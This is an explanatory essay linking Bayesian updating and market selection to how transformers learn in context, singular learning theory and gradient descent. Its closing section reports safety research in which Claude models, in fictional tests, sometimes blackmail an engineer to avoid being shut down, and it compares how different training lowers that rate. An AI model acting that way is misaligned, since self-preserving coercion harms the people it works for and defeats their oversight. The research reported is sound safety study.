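The form of the prior also matters. In the standard priors, a bidder who thinks there is less noise also thinks the coefficients are smaller. If her vague beliefs about the coefficients don't depend on the noise, each useless variable lowers her confidence by twice as much, and she wins only if $\chi^2_k>2k$. That happens 16% of the time with one useless variable and 3% with ten. A statistician using Akaike's information criterion, which subtracts one from a model's best log-probability for each parameter, would make the same choice. The BIC, which approximates relative wealth, instead uses a penalty that grows with the amount of data.

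### Confidence now and accuracy so far

Suppose instead that the bidder with the right list of variables and the bidder with a useless extra variable bet against each other on every new value of $y$. After many rounds their forecasts are almost identical, so luck would often decide an auction held at that point. But their wealth also depends on their losses in all the earlier rounds, and the bidder with the extra variable eventually loses her whole share, as Dov did against Una.

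A market also makes people pay for overconfidence, unlike a single auction. After five observations, Lena expects an error of 1.82 and bids accordingly, but her profit depends on her actual error of 2.30. If she had to buy many such assets with her earlier winnings, she would run out of money. Selection by confidence can therefore last only if overconfident winners don't have to depend on their own profits, or if new overconfident bidders keep replacing them.

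New industries may fit that description. The published version, *Competing Models* (2022), argues that entrepreneurs and investors with simple models will be overrepresented in new sectors, where there is little data. It also applies the large-sample result to finance, where researchers have proposed many "factors" to explain why some stocks return more than others. If research attention goes to whoever is most confident, useless factors can persist even with long records of returns.

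### Beliefs that spread by their payoffs

Economists have also studied populations in which models spread according to how well the people who hold them do. A model's spread then depends on the decisions it leads people to make, and a more accurate model can lead to a worse decision.

In *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2020), each generation inherits a set of hypotheses from the previous one, fits it to the data that generation produced, and acts on the hypothesis nearest to the truth in relative entropy. Sets of hypotheses whose holders earn more become more common. Fudenberg and Lanzani then ask what happens if a few people start to consider additional hypotheses.

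One example concerns sellers who can charge either 2 or 10 for a product. Their average sales are 42 units minus four times the price, so a price of 2 earns 68 on average and a price of 10 earns 20. The sellers rule out this demand curve because they believe that sales would be at most 40 at a price of zero and fall by at most 3⅓ for each unit of price. The best fit within those limits sets both numbers to their maximum, which makes both prices appear to earn 66.7. Since the sellers are indifferent, some can charge 2 and others 10. Suppose 35 out of 36 charge 2.

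Now a few sellers allow for slightly higher values of both numbers. Nearly all their data come from sales at a price of 2, where customers bought 34 units and the old model predicted 33.3. Raising the starting level of sales corrects this error best. The new model fits the data better but makes the high price look more profitable. These sellers charge 10, earn 20 and die out, while those using the old model survive.

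The outcome depends on how much data there is on the high price. If more than about 3% of sellers charged 10, there would be more evidence of how sharply sales fall, and the few sellers who considered more hypotheses would mostly revise the slope, charge 2 and spread. The old model can survive some small improvements on it, but it would lose to anyone whose hypotheses included the true demand curve, because that person would learn the curve and charge 2.

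In games, a player with a wrong model can earn more than one with a correct model. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) gives an example with two firms that sell the same product. Production is free, and the average price is 1 minus the total quantity the firms produce. If both firms understand this, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. Now suppose one of them instead faces a newcomer that believes each extra unit lowers the price by only half as much as it really does. The newcomer produces 1/2. Its rival, which understands the market and expects this, cuts back to 1/4. The newcomer earns 1/8, more than the 1/9 that firms with the correct model earn against each other, and the rival earns only 1/16.

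The newcomer sees an average price of 1/4 and concludes that the price would be 5/8 if nobody produced anything, when it would really be 1. This mistake offsets its mistake about the slope, so its model predicts the average price exactly, and it never learns from its data that the model is wrong.

The mistake raises the newcomer's profit because it makes the newcomer produce more than a correct firm would, and the rival responds by producing less. He and Libgober show that if firms couldn't tell which kind of rival they faced, a correct model would never do worse than a mistaken one in a market like this. If every firm adopts the mistaken slope, each produces 0.4 and earns 0.08, less than the 1/9 it earned when all were correct. A firm that then arrived with the correct slope would earn only 0.07, so the mistake would persist.

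## Transformers trained on few or many tasks

A neural network can also behave like a Bayesian, with a prior acquired from its training data. Large language models are transformers, networks that predict what comes next in a sequence. Training adjusts a transformer's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, and the weights then stay fixed. Yet a transformer can often solve a new instance of an unfamiliar problem when its input includes a few worked examples, an ability called in-context learning. In simple settings, researchers can work out which prior would lead a Bayesian to make the same predictions.

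Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one transformer on tosses of coins that landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins whose biases were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Every training sequence came from a new coin, so the transformers could learn only how the biases were distributed. On new coins with biases of 20% and 80%, the first transformer beat the second by 2.293 bits (1.59 nats) over 256 predictions, close to the 2.290 bits between two exact Bayesians with the matching priors. The first transformer predicts like Cleo, who considered two biases, and the second like Una, who considered them all. Someone who bet on the first transformer's forecasts would typically end up 4.9 times as rich as someone who bet on the second's.

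Training has this effect because it raises the average log-probability that a transformer assigns to its training sequences. If each sequence comes from a new coin, no predictor can have a higher expected log-probability than a Bayesian whose prior matches the distribution of the coins.

### A list of regression problems

The match can break down if the training data reuse a limited set of problems. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task $w$ and each input $x$ is a vector of eight numbers, and the answer is $y=w\cdot x$ plus normal noise with variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. Before training, they drew a fixed set of $M$ tasks from a standard normal distribution. Each training sequence used one of these tasks and contained sixteen new inputs with their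 answers. The transformer predicted each answer from its input and the pairs before it. In the main runs, it trained on 128 million sequences.

They compared the transformer with two Bayesians. The first has a finite prior that gives each of the $M$ training tasks a probability of $1/M$. After $k$ example pairs, its weight on task $w_i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big),$$

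and it predicts with the weighted average of the tasks. Call it the list predictor. The second Bayesian has a continuous prior, the normal distribution from which the tasks came. Its predictions are those of ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the estimate slightly towards zero:

$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs so far. The list predictor has the lowest possible average error on the training tasks, and ridge regression has the lowest possible average error on new tasks from the same normal distribution.

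With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer did as well as the list predictor on those tasks and almost as badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of training on more sequences reversed at a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, the transformer's predictions became more like the list predictor's, and above it they became more like ridge regression's, although the list predictor would still have had a lower training error.

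Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer was simply remembering a long list of tasks imprecisely. They replaced each task on the list with a small normal cloud around it and chose the cloud width that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better on new tasks than this blurred list. When the tasks came from a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than the normal, transformers above the threshold matched the best predictor for that distribution, so ridge regression isn't just their default.

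### What each prior costs

The theory of survival makes it possible to compare the two Bayesians as bettors. (The transformers in this experiment output a single number and not a probability distribution, so the comparison applies to them only indirectly.) If the true task is on the list, the bound for finite priors limits the list predictor's total loss to $\log M$, relative to someone who knows the task. Ridge regression has to estimate $d=8$ parameters, so its loss grows like $\frac d2\log n$ after $n$ examples. Its exact average loss is

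$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\log\det\!\Big(I+\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}\Big)\;\approx\;\frac d2\log\frac{n}{\sigma^2}.$$

The approximation gives 16.6 for sixteen examples, and the exact average is 15.4.

With 64 tasks, the list predictor can lose at most 4.2 in total, and ridge regression has lost more than that on average after three examples. With 32,768 tasks, the limit is 10.4, and ridge regression passes it after eight examples. Over a full sequence, a bettor using the 32,768-task list would finish with log-wealth at least 5.0 higher on average than one using ridge regression.

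The two quantities are equal when $\log M=15.4$, or about 4.7 million tasks. If we ignored the noise and kept only the leading term, they would be equal at $M=n^{d/2}=16^4=65{,}536$. Further experiments by Raventós and colleagues show that this value is close to the observed threshold only by coincidence. They doubled the dimension twice and increased the number of examples and the noise variance in proportion.

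| Dimension | Examples per sequence | List length at which the costs are equal | Observed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 4.7 million | about 16,000 |
| 16 | 32 | 26 trillion | about 33,000 |
| 32 | 64 | 8 × 10²⁶ | about 66,000 |

Each doubling of the dimension roughly squares the list length at which the costs are equal, but it only doubles the observed threshold.

There is no reason for the two to coincide. On the training tasks, the list predictor is never worse on average than ridge regression, however long the list. This holds even when $\log M$ exceeds ridge regression's loss, because $\log M$ is only the most that the list predictor can lose. On a longer list, many tasks are too similar to tell apart from sixteen noisy examples. The list predictor's actual loss then approaches that of ridge regression from below, much as the learner with 999 possible biases at first did no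 better than one with a continuous prior.

The extra loss of $\log M$ also applies only to a learner who already knows the list. A transformer has to discover the tasks during training and store them in its weights, and 32,768 tasks in eight dimensions amount to 262,144 numbers. Each task appeared in about 3,900 training sequences, so the transformer had enough data for this. But training has to find weights that store the numbers and compare them with the examples, and a smaller network has less room for the numbers. In a smaller transformer, Raventós and colleagues found the threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also lowered the threshold.

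### Why training can favour the broader prior

Although the list predictor always has the lower training error, training can produce something else, partly because transformers often learn ridge regression first. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on the same kind of problem, with half the noise variance. By the end of training, those trained on up to 128 tasks predicted like the list predictor, and those trained on 362 or more predicted like ridge regression. (At this noise level, the two Bayesians' losses would be equal at about 70 million tasks.) But the transformers trained on 16 to 128 tasks first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it, so their errors on new tasks fell and then rose again.

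Carroll and colleagues explain this as a changing balance between accuracy and complexity, using the learning coefficient to measure complexity. A simple but less accurate solution can lead until enough data accumulate, as Una led Dov when her assumption was slightly wrong. Their estimates partly fit this account. The transformers' coefficient rose with the number of tasks and overtook ridge regression's at roughly the list length where the temporary phase began. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, which suggests that the transformers stored the longer lists incompletely.

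Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same idea into a formula. They model a transformer's prediction as a blend, with weight $p$ on the list predictor and $1-p$ on the Bayesian with the broad prior. After $N$ training steps,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K .$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the list predictor's advantage in training loss, and $\Delta K$ is its extra complexity. They estimate each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data, and raise the result to a power $\beta$. They fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to each set of 11 training runs. In linear regression, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on average, and it did about as well at predicting draws from urns and classifying items. It also correctly predicted that the time before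 a transformer switches to the list predictor grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Wider networks switched sooner, as if they penalised complexity less.

More recently, Turnbull and Simon (2026) show in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that ridge regression is approximately the simple part of the list predictor, so their explanation doesn't involve a contest between two solutions. They write the list predictor as a sum of polynomial terms in the example pairs. The terms up to degree three depend only on the mean and covariance of the tasks, and they nearly reproduce ridge regression if the tasks are spread equally in all directions. Higher terms depend on finer features of the list, such as its skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are). Turnbull and Simon derive that kernel regression, a method simpler than a transformer,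 learns the terms in order of degree, so it passes through something close to ridge regression before it reaches the list predictor.

They tested this on transformers by changing the list while keeping its length at 256 tasks. With ordinary random tasks, the transformer first approached ridge regression and then memorised the list. When they adjusted the tasks so that 30% of the list's excess kurtosis remained, the transformer memorised the list later. When they removed all the excess kurtosis, it kept predicting well on new tasks throughout training. A related network needed only four tasks in three dimensions to do nearly as well as ridge regression on new tasks, because those four had a mean of zero and the same spread in every direction. These results are strong evidence that the number of tasks matters mainly because a longer random list resembles the normal distribution more closely.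 The compressed size of the list, which Wurgaft and colleagues use, does not obviously explain these differences.

### Whether the list wins in the end

Researchers disagree about whether a transformer above the threshold would eventually memorise the list. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller transformers for four times as long, up to 2 million steps, and the threshold did not move. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that this test measured only the distance to ridge regression. In their runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformer moved closer to both ridge regression and the list predictor, but approached the list predictor faster. They expect it to switch to the list predictor eventually, though this could take extremely long. Carroll and colleagues also note that the Bayesian account implies an eventual switch, but they don't settle why they saw none with long lists.

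Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on Markov chains with ten states, in which the chances of the next state depend on the current one. They found evidence for two thresholds in the number of chains, $K$. Below the first, the parts of the network that memorise chains develop before those that can handle any chain, and the transformer memorises without generalising first. Between the first threshold and the second, $K_2$, it generalises for a time and then memorises. That time grows roughly as $1/(K_2-K)^2$, so it becomes infinite at $K_2$. Above $K_2$, the network seems unable to store and retrieve any of the chains reliably.

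If they are right, both sides of the dispute are partly correct, because a network should drift slowly towards the list below the storage limit and stay with ridge regression permanently above it. The limit would depend on the size of the network, which fits the lower threshold in the smaller transformers. But the evidence for a permanent state comes from extrapolating finite runs.

### Tasks outside the list

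On a new task, the list predictor has the same problem as Gus, whose list left out the true bias. Suppose a regression has a single input number, and the list contains slopes of 1 and 3 while the true slope is 1.8. With a noise variance of 0.25, each example multiplies the odds in favour of the nearer slope, 1, by about five in a typical run. After sixteen examples the list predictor puts almost all its probability on that slope, and its predictions have an average squared error of 0.64 on top of the noise. Ridge regression's error is about 0.016 by then and continues to fall.

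Raventós and colleagues tested their transformers on tasks between two tasks from the training list. A transformer trained on 32 tasks did as poorly as the list predictor at the midpoint. One trained on 1,024 did better than the list predictor but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression at every point between the two tasks. A transformer that has come to predict like the list predictor may still keep some of its earlier ability. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports that removing memorised information from such a transformer closed about half the gap between its performance on new tasks and its earlier best.

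The new tasks in these experiments came from the same distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) points out that training on many similar tasks may produce a transformer that handles new tasks only within their range. To measure how a transformer fails outside that range, Feder and Urbanke trained one on sequences from an alphabet of 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of hidden coordinates that changed independently, and then shuffled the symbols' labels. A Bayesian with the training prior cannot represent the shuffled source, so the theory predicts a permanent loss. After 1,024 symbols, this Bayesian was still losing 2.30 bits per symbol relative to someone who knew the source, and the transformer was losing 2.31.

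### Evidence against the Bayesian reading

Raventós and colleagues called in-context learning above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the best predictor for the training distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues object that ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a different prior. The dispute is partly about words, because any forecasting rule matches some Bayesian's forecasts. Saying that a transformer is Bayesian can therefore be wrong only if the claim restricts the prior, for example to a distribution over tasks in which the order of the examples doesn't matter.

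The blend in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula doesn't behave like such a Bayesian, because $p$ depends on the length of training and the number of tasks but not on the examples in the input. A Bayesian who gave half her prior to the list and half to the normal distribution would shift almost entirely to the normal distribution within a few examples if the true task were far from any on the list. Their fits cover only sequences from the training tasks, so they don't show how the transformers respond to sequences from other tasks. They also found that when the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, stayed constant, $p$ often levelled off below one, whereas a Bayesian would have moved all the way to the list.

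Two Bayesians with different posteriors over tasks can make the same point prediction if their posteriors have the same average, so similar predictions don't prove that a transformer has a particular prior. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, therefore tried to recover the posterior. They gave a transformer some examples followed by a random new input, drew an answer from its forecast, added the pair to the examples and repeated this many times. They then fitted a regression to the whole sequence, which gives one draw from the transformer's implied posterior. Starting with no examples gives a draw from its prior.

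The prior recovered from a transformer trained on eight regression tasks was concentrated near those eight. After examples of a listed task, the recovered posterior closely matched the list predictor's, but after eight examples of an unlisted task, it matched neither Bayesian predictor's. Aswadi and colleagues can't tell whether the transformer really departs from both predictors or their method fails there, because the method assumes that the order of the examples eventually stops mattering to the transformer. When the task was to predict draws from urns, the recovered posterior matched the list predictor's on unlisted tasks as well.

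Experiments with language models are harder to interpret. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) notes that nobody knows the correct posterior for natural-language tasks, so similar behaviour could come from Bayesian inference or from learned shortcuts. But researchers can still test whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. Una, for example, gives heads a probability of 50% before the first toss, and will give it 66.7% after a head or 33.3% after a tail. The average of these two later forecasts, weighted by her own probabilities for the first toss, equals her original 50%. This equality, called the martingale property, must hold for any Bayesian who thinks the order of the data is irrelevant. Falck, Wang and Holmes tested large language models for it in 2024 and found violations, which are evidence against those models doing this kind of Bayesian inference.

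## Whether training selects AI models as a market selects traders

Feder and Urbanke's transformers came close to exact Bayesians because training scored them by the log-probability they gave to each toss. The same score determines a trader's wealth, and language models learn to predict text from it. But a market moves money among many traders, while training adjusts one network step by step, so the same score may favour different learners.

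### Log loss as lost wealth

A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its log loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Over a whole text, the losses add up to minus the log of the probability the model gave the text. If we treat tokens as the states of a betting market, the difference between two models' total losses is the log of the wealth ratio between two traders who start with equal wealth and bet according to the models' forecasts. For example, if one model loses an average of 2.00 per token and another loses 1.99, the trader using the second model would be about 22,000 times as rich as the other after 1,000 tokens.

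*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses the same total to measure compression. A program with access to the first model could store those 1,000 tokens in about 2,900 bits, which is the total loss of 2,000 converted from natural logarithms to base 2.

The equivalence also holds while a network is still learning, as long as each text appears only once in training. The network then forecasts every token before training on it, as a trader bets before the toss. Its total training loss is the log-wealth that a trader would lose while learning. A second pass through the same texts would break the equivalence, because the network would be forecasting tokens it had already trained on.

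Developers usually compare models by their loss at the end of training, which penalizes slow learners less than a market does. After 10,000 rounds, Dov loses only about 0.00005 more per round than Una, so a developer could hardly tell them apart. But his earlier losses have left him with 1/56 of her wealth.

### The replicator equation

As Shalizi pointed out, Bayes' rule has the form of the replicator equation, so it also describes how competing strains of bacteria grow. Suppose two strains start in equal numbers. In a warm week, each cell of the first strain leaves seven descendants and each cell of the second leaves six. In a cold week, they leave three and four, respectively. After one warm week, the first strain makes up 53.8% of the population, the same as Ana's share of the wealth after one head.

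Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that would have lowered the loss on the latest batch of examples. Ida's fund, with one manager who believes in a 60% coin and one who believes in an 80% coin, shows how this differs from Bayes' rule. Let $w$ be the share of money with the 80% manager, and $\bar p$ the fund's overall forecast. Under Bayes' rule, each toss changes the log-odds between the managers by $\log(p_{80}/p_{60})$, where $p_{80}$ and $p_{60}$ are the probabilities they gave to the side that came up. If Ida uses gradient descent with step size $\eta$ to adjust the log-odds, each toss changes them by

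$$\eta\,w(1-w)\,\frac{p_{80}(s)-p_{60}(s)}{\bar p(s)} .$$

On the 70% coin, these changes average zero when the overall forecast is 70%. Gradient descent therefore keeps the fund near an equal split, which gives the correct forecast, while Bayes' rule puts everything on 60%. Gradient descent adjusts the parts of a predictor to improve their joint forecast, whereas a market pays each trader for her own forecast.

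The factor $w(1-w)$ makes gradient descent slow to increase the weight of a part that has very little. If a manager holds a millionth of the money, good forecasts raise her log-odds roughly 250,000 times more slowly than they would at an equal split. Under Bayes' rule, the same forecasts raise her log-odds by the same amount however little she holds.

### What a large network costs

If a network with a billion parameters incurred the usual penalty of $\frac d2\log n$, it would lose about 10 nats per token over its first billion tokens, nearly as much as it would lose by guessing at random among 50,000 tokens. In practice, larger language models usually predict the same text better than smaller ones. One reason is that a small network may be unable to represent the patterns in the text, as Una could not represent the truth when her assumption was wrong. Another is that the number of parameters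 overstates how much a network has to learn.

The penalty of half a logarithm per parameter assumes that different parameter values give different predictions. In a network, swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the parameters but not the predictions. If a neuron has no effect on the output, its incoming weights can take any value. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such models and set it out in a 2009 book.

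The theory starts from the share of the prior that lies close to the truth. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of all parameter settings whose relative entropy is at most $\varepsilon$. Watanabe showed that, for a wide class of models, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity, and $c$ is a constant. After $n$ observations, a learner keeps roughly the money she gave to settings with a relative entropy below about $1/n$, so she trails an informed trader by about

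$$\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n .$$

In an ordinary model $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$, which gives back the usual penalty.

A coin example shows how a learner with more parameters can fall less far behind. Suppose the chance of heads is $0.7+ab$, and a learner spreads her prior evenly over values of $a$ and $b$ between −0.5 and 0.5. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, every setting with $a=0$ or $b=0$ is correct, so $\lambda$ is ½ and $m$ is 2. After 10,000 tosses with 7,000 heads, Ana is about 9 times as rich as this learner. She is about 44 times as rich as a one-parameter learner who considers the same range of biases equally likely. The two-parameter learner does better because her prior puts more probability near 70%. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time instead, an informed trader is 54 times as rich as the two-parameter learner and 50 times as rich as the one-parameter learner.

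Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, simulated a learner who believes that her data come from a mixture of two normal distributions and must estimate their means and the mixing proportion. When the data did come from such a mixture, her loss grew by 1.49 for each unit of $\log n$, close to the 1.5 that three parameters imply. When they came from a single normal distribution, it grew by only 0.81, and singular learning theory predicts 0.75. Many parameter values produce the same single normal distribution, since the proportion doesn't matter if the means are equal, and a component's mean doesn't matter if its proportion is zero.

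The coefficient depends on the unknown truth, so nobody can calculate it from the model alone. Researchers usually estimate a local version instead, which covers only the parameters around one trained solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, explains that small changes to the weights are more likely to raise the loss when the local coefficient is large.

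Some estimates of the local coefficient for real networks are far smaller than the number of parameters. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) reports values of 32 to 160 for a range of language and image models. For one language model with 33 million parameters, the estimate is 39, whereas half the parameter count is more than 16 million.

Urdshals and colleagues checked such estimates against compression. They rounded the weights of Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, to fewer and fewer allowed values until the loss rose by 0.5 per token. Over much of training, the number of values needed rose linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 for the checkpoints included in the fit. This suggests that the estimates track something real about complexity. But the researchers caution that the estimates depend on how they set up the calculation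 and probably differ from the true coefficients. The tolerance of 0.5 is also very wide for a bettor, who would lose 39% of her relative wealth per token.

Other measurements suggest a much larger $\lambda$. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that randomly drawn weights would produce a network that predicts almost the same text as a trained one. For Pythia 31M, a small model, the chance was one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. As they required closer agreement, this probability fell about as fast as it would in an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, which would make $\lambda$ half the parameter count. They suspect that their result conflicts with the small coefficients because they measured changes in forecasts instead of changes in loss, or because their prior limits how far irrelevant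 weights can vary.

On the high estimate, the survival bound implies that a Bayesian whose prior was the distribution of random starting weights would trail the trained Pythia model by up to about 0.9 billion in log-wealth over the model's 300 billion training tokens. That is only 0.003 per token, which hardly matters to a developer, but the accumulated gap could cost a trader practically all their wealth.

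### Does gradient descent find what Bayes' rule favours?

The learning coefficient describes a Bayesian who considers all settings of the weights at once. Experiments are needed to determine whether it also describes gradient descent.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They repeated this a million times from different random weights, stopping each run when the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They recorded how each network labelled 100 new images. There are about $10^{30}$ ways to label 100 images, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the runs. For comparison, they drew a million labellings from an approximate Bayesian posterior whose prior came from networks with random weights. The labellings that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the SGD runs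 and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws.

Every network in the comparison fitted the training images perfectly, so the preference for a few labellings must come mostly from the prior. Random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. Mingard and colleagues also found smaller differences that depended on the details of training, and the Bayesian draws made slightly fewer errors on the new images, 1.61% against 1.88% for the trained networks. Agreement on 100 images with two possible labels is a much weaker test than agreement on everything a language model might write.

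*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies how a network moves from one solution to another. The network compresses six numbers into two and tries to reconstruct them. In its typical solutions, the weights form regular polygons. The pentagon has a lower learning coefficient than the hexagon (7 against 8.5) but a higher loss (0.069 against 0.048). With little data, the posterior should favour the pentagon, just as Una led Dov while her assumption was nearly right. The theory predicts a switch to the hexagon at about 600 examples, and when Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, they saw it between 600 and 700.

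Their training runs went from squares to other squares or to pentagons, but they did not see gradient descent go from pentagons to hexagons, as the posterior did. They concluded that a change in the posterior need not occur in training, since the two solutions may be far apart or separated by weights with high loss. They conjectured that whenever training does jump from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same jump at some amount of data.

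More recent work also distinguishes which solution the posterior favours from when training reaches it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks that learn addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Such networks often memorise their training examples, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly learn the general rule, which is called grokking. If memorising and the general rule fit the examples equally well, the posterior favours whichever has the lower coefficient, by about $(\lambda_a-\lambda_b)\log n$ in log-probability. Cullen and colleagues report that the estimated coefficient tracks when the network starts to generalise.

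However, $n$ stays fixed throughout grokking, because the network keeps seeing the same examples. A Bayesian with those examples would favour the general rule from the start, but the network takes time to reach it, and the formula doesn't predict how long. Nor do networks automatically have a low coefficient. In the one-hidden-layer networks they analysed, each neuron with $d$ inputs and $p$ outputs typically adds $(d+p-1)/2$ to the coefficient, barely less than half of its $d+p$ weights. The coefficient falls well below half the number of weights in very wide networks or in solutions that use few of the available neurons.

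Hennick and De Baerdemacker tried to correct for which solutions stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can reach. They trained many copies of a network to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points, and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured a different cluster than the approximate posterior did. After they adjusted the SGD frequencies for how easily training moves around each region, the two distributions almost matched, with a relative entropy of 0.009. But they chose a scale in the adjustment by comparing their theory with the observed SGD frequencies, which makes the close match less impressive, and the task was very simple.

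Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training samples exactly from the posterior of any real network. Gradient descent settles much faster in directions where the loss is steep, and its noise varies by direction, so it doesn't reproduce the posterior on small scales. They find it more plausible that training ends up in each large region of good solutions with a probability roughly proportional to that region's prior probability.

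On this evidence, Bayes' rule gives a good first guess at which solution gradient descent finds on small problems, but it predicts the timing poorly. The transformers in the task-diversity experiments fit this pattern, since some of them behaved like ridge regression before memorising their training tasks.

### One network, a finite run and other rewards

A market can select the best hypothesis on a list because it funds all of them from the start. When the evidence begins to favor a different hypothesis, money moves to the trader who already holds it. A network has only one set of weights at a time, so it must reach a better solution in small steps, each of which usually lowers the loss. The network may contain the beginnings of several solutions, but as Ida's fund showed, gradient descent strengthens a weak one very slowly.

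Training also ends after a finite number of rounds, whereas the survival results describe what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit. Some of the effects are very slow, so a training run may stop long before a small permanent error outweighs the extra error from learning more parameters.

Training differs most from a market after a language model has learned to predict text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If a model receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess about the 70% coin and 0 for each wrong one, it does best by always guessing heads, which yields an average of 0.70 per toss. Guessing heads 70% of the time would yield only 0.58. A trader who always bet everything on heads would go bankrupt at the first tail.

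Developers often penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the relative entropy between the new behaviour and the old, the best attainable policy gives response $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its original probability and $r(y)$ its reward. This has the same form as Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, and $e^{r/\beta}$ replaces the probability of the data. It favours accurate responses only if the reward depends on accuracy.

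The prior matters even more in practice than in the formula, because the model can learn only from responses it tries. If $\beta$ is 0.2, an extra reward of 1 multiplies a response's odds by about 148, so a response that began with a probability of one in a million would remain rare. Before training, the model would have only a 1% chance of producing that response even once in 10,000 attempts.

### Models that agree on all the training data

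Suppose Ana believes that a coin will land heads 70% of the time forever, and Hal believes that it will do so until round 10,000 and then land heads only 30% of the time. They make the same bets for the first 10,000 rounds, so the ratio of their wealth can't change. A Bayesian who considers both hypotheses also keeps her prior odds between them during those rounds.

In a market, betting continues after round 10,000, so if Ana is right, Hal then loses an average of 0.34 in log-wealth per round and has almost nothing left within a few dozen rounds. But if those 10,000 rounds were a model's training data, the difference between Ana and Hal would appear only once people were using the model.

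When two models fit the training data equally well, something other than fit determines which one training produces. *Patterning* (2026) points out that, for a Bayesian, the learning coefficient decides between solutions with equal loss. Scherlis and Belrose give some evidence that this can favour good behaviour. They trained an image classifier to do well on its training images but badly on a separate set. The weights that reproduce its behaviour took up a smaller share of the prior than those of a normal classifier, and the difference was measurable on training images where the two classifiers behaved alike. They tested only one kind of bad behaviour, which they had to force on the network. Other kinds might be simpler than the behaviour a developer wants.

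Anthropic encountered a practical form of the problem when it tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, a model pursuing a goal has a chance to act unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) further trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on several kinds of examples.

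| Additional training | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of such explanations | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

A separate automated audit covering a wider range of situations could distinguish the last two models, which the tests alone can't do. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the tests lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour on the tests but not on such audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misbehaviour on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it still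 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Their explanation is that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including stories about AIs that behave badly. In support, they found that Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had another name. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs changed the prior, in Bayesian terms, and cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% without using similar dilemmas.

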